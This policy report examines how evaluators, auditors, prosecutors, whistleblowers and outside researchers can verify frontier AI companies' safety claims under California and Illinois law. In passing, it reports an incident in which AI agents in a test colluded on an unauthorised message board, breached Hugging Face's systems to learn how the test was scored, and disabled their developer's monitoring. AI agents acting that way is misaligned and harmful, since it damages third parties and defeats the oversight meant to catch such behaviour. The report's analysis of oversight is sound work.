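An outside evaluator's findings depend heavily on which version of the model the company provides. A public version that refuses requests for help with hacking may look harmless, while the company's staff use one that doesn't refuse. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter on this and related problems, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). They wanted several groups of evaluators to have the same access as the companies' own safety staff, and full editorial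 control over what they write. Without that control, a company could commission five evaluations and publish only the most favorable.

Anthropic pledged that month to have outside evaluators embedded in the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. An evaluator present during training could notice a test that the company ran but left out of its system card, whereas someone who arrived later with only the card and the model could not know about the test. These pledges are also non-binding. To find out whether the companies have kept them, an outsider would need to know who the evaluators are, when they started, which systems they can see and whether they can publish without permission. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that the governor's September order asked experts whether California should require such on-site evaluation.

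Evaluators can also investigate after something has gone wrong. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, published reviews of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. It thought the agents had attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

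Hugging Face could hardly have worked this out from its own servers. The investigators added an independent reading of what the agents had written, so readers did not have to accept OpenAI's interpretation. They were less able to notice missing records, because OpenAI held most of the evidence. They also began work after the attack had become public. This kind of investigation offers little protection against a company that conceals an incident, because such a company would not invite investigators.

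### Officials who can demand documents

A prosecutor can investigate a developer without its consent. California's Attorney General can issue subpoenas, and did so to OpenAI before suing it. Subpoenaed internal messages might show that executives knew a published statement was false when they made it. Auditors who sample approvals will rarely see such messages, so a prosecutor's investigation is probably the best check on deliberate lying. Taxpayers pay for the investigation, and much of the evidence may become public if the case reaches court.

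The Attorney General's investigations are also slow and selective. The office can investigate only a few companies at a time and will usually start with those already in the news. A company with a false but plausible report, no known incidents and no unhappy employees is unlikely to be investigated.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a more regular check, which California's Government Operations Agency proposed in November 2026. Licensed verification organisations would have sufficient access to the models, assess them continuously and send their unredacted findings to state regulators. Officials would then see what the developer had removed from the public version, which the Illinois law does not provide for.

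Under the proposal, the state rather than each company would also set the minimum standards, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). An auditor could then mark down a company for a weak framework, even if the company had followed it fully. Gillian Hadfield, who had praised the flexibility of the Seoul commitments two years earlier, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the plan. The proposals have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them, and legislators could not introduce new bills before 7 December.

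### Employees who report concerns

Employees know things that no visitor would see, such as whether a committee that looks impressive in the framework has ever refused anything, or whether staff stopped running a test because the results were inconvenient. They are therefore the people most likely to reveal that a company's practice doesn't match its policy. But they take a large risk by speaking, because they depend on the company for their salary and, in many cases, for shares in it.

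SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who disclose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). This special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group.

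An engineer who maintains servers might notice that the monitoring of a powerful model has been off for a month. Her role may not make her a covered employee under SB 53, but California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities. If the company's framework promised continuous monitoring, switching it off could violate SB 53, and she would have a good claim to that protection. If it promised only "appropriate" monitoring, she might be reporting something dangerous but legal, so a vague framework weakens the employee's position as well as the Attorney General's.

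These protections have a gap, though "illusion" seems too strong a word given the general law. The gap is wider for contractors and former employees. The governor's advisers want to extend SB 53's protections to both groups, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Former employees can be particularly useful because they know the company and no longer fear being fired.

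The Illinois law has a similarly narrow definition of a covered employee. It requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, tell employees every month what has happened to their complaints, and report every quarter to officers and directors who are not implicated. Covered employees can also call a hotline run by the Attorney General. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

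The public rarely sees an employee's report unless the employee also goes to a journalist. One person may misunderstand what happened or have a grudge, so a tip is best treated as a reason to look at the records.

### Researchers outside the company

Academics, campaigners and journalists can examine what a company publishes and how its public models behave. Their work is funded by grants, donations or readers, so they don't need the company's approval, and they usually publish all their findings. They are well placed to notice a missing model card or a contradiction between two documents, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's framework and system card. They would probably miss a lie that a company repeated in both documents.

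The records of organisations that AI agents break into are the nearest equivalent of the government's air monitors. Hugging Face's logs were valuable because OpenAI did not control them. Such records cover only attacks that reach someone else's systems, and only if the victim notices.

| Checker | What the checker can see | Who pays | Who receives the findings | What the checker is most likely to catch |
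|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor in Illinois | Internal records needed for the audit | The developer | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | A step in the framework that staff skipped |
| Evaluator | The model and, with enough access, records of its training and tests | The developer, donors or a government | Depends on the contract | A system card that understates what a model can do |
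| Attorney General | Any relevant documents, through subpoenas | Taxpayers | The court, and often the public | A statement that managers knew was false |
| Employee | Daily practice in one part of the company | The developer | Managers or officials | A safeguard that exists only on paper |
| Outside researcher | Public documents and public models | Grants, donations or readers | Everyone | A missing report, or two that conflict |

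### Proposals to report more

None of these checkers can compare an incident report with the facts if the law doesn't require a report. OpenAI proposed a remedy in August 2026, asking California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potentially serious incidents. The Next Web quotes OpenAI's definition of such incidents, which covers "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

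The Hugging Face attack would fit this definition. The word "could" might also cover near misses, so officials would learn about weaknesses before anyone suffered a loss. But the definition requires a third party. If agents disabled their developer's own monitoring, as OpenAI's did, but never touched anyone else's systems, the developer would not have to report it.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, welcomed the proposal's specific request and thought it helped to have OpenAI acknowledge that a model can be dangerous before it is released. Pranav Dixit of *Business Insider* more cynically suggested that OpenAI could boast about how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Both may be right, and a reporting duty would apply to OpenAI's competitors whatever OpenAI's motives.

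The governor's advisers want companies to report a wider range of incidents, and to do so within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Because researchers can't see the reports, faster reporting would mainly help officials who may need to warn other potential victims.

*Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), defends SB 53's basic design. It argues that early rules may entrench the wrong policies, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies choose their own practices while the government collects evidence for later rules. For this to work, the study argues, California will have to strengthen its system of evaluators, ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and develop a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

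The study says that early choices, such as how detailed safety frameworks are and how officials sort incident reports by urgency, will shape California's approach for years. An auditor can test a specific commitment like "two named managers approve each copy of the weights", but would find almost nothing to test in "we take a risk-based approach to access".

Several contributors to the study have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was in its advisory group, is at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, works for the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports. The study discloses these moves and states that all three finished their work on it first. The moves don't show that the study is biased, and readers can take them into account. They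 also suggest that few people have the relevant expertise, and auditors will have to recruit from the same small group.

AB 1405 deals with only part of that problem. An individual may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, and may not audit work for which they had material responsibility there in the previous 12 months. Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped that rule, so an auditor could apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

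### Auditors who want to be hired again

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has quoted evaluators as saying of developers, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Rules against paying for a particular result don't remove this pressure, because auditors can still be rewarded for a gentle report with a contract the next year.

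Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The pool would work better if someone other than the company also chose the auditor, because strict auditors would otherwise still lose work to lenient ones. California's advisers suggest that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lose their independence, and consider assigning them to companies. Assigned auditors would still need the company's cooperation to navigate its systems, but they would no longer lose the job over a poor relationship with the company.

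### Secrets, costs and missing standards

Companies reasonably worry about security, because every auditor who learns how a company guards its model weights is another person a spy could bribe or hack. The risk is manageable if auditors examine the records on the company's premises and take no copies, which Illinois would allow a developer to insist on. The need for secrecy is also a much better reason to withhold details from the public than from regulators. Even so, a company could publish that 20 of 400 people had unapproved access without helping thieves get in.

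The cost to small AI developers is a weaker objection, because Illinois requires audits only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Even a $2.5 million audit would take less than 0.5% of a covered company's revenue. Fees may be a bigger problem for small auditors. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The final law lets the agency charge fees up to its reasonable costs. If it recovered $5 million a year from 50 auditors, each would pay an average of $100,000. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a research non-profit with a dozen staff might leave the market, and companies would have fewer specialists to choose from.

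Laura Bennett, representing the California Chamber of Commerce, called AB 1405 "premature" because auditors have no objective standards to apply, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on an earlier draft. She feared that a register without standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and create distrust. The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

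Her objection is much weaker for some questions than for others. Checking whether a manager approved each copy of the weights requires no new science, and accountants have long done similar work. It is much harder to judge whether a safeguard will stop a determined terrorist from getting help with a weapon, and two competent evaluators might well disagree. SB 813 requires the state to set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. Companies could use these groups to argue for easy tests, but without their engineers the groups might choose tests that don't work.

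Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. Regulators could also occasionally have two auditors examine the same company separately, as Wang and colleagues did with their two scorers. If the auditors often reached different conclusions, a clean opinion from either would deserve little trust.
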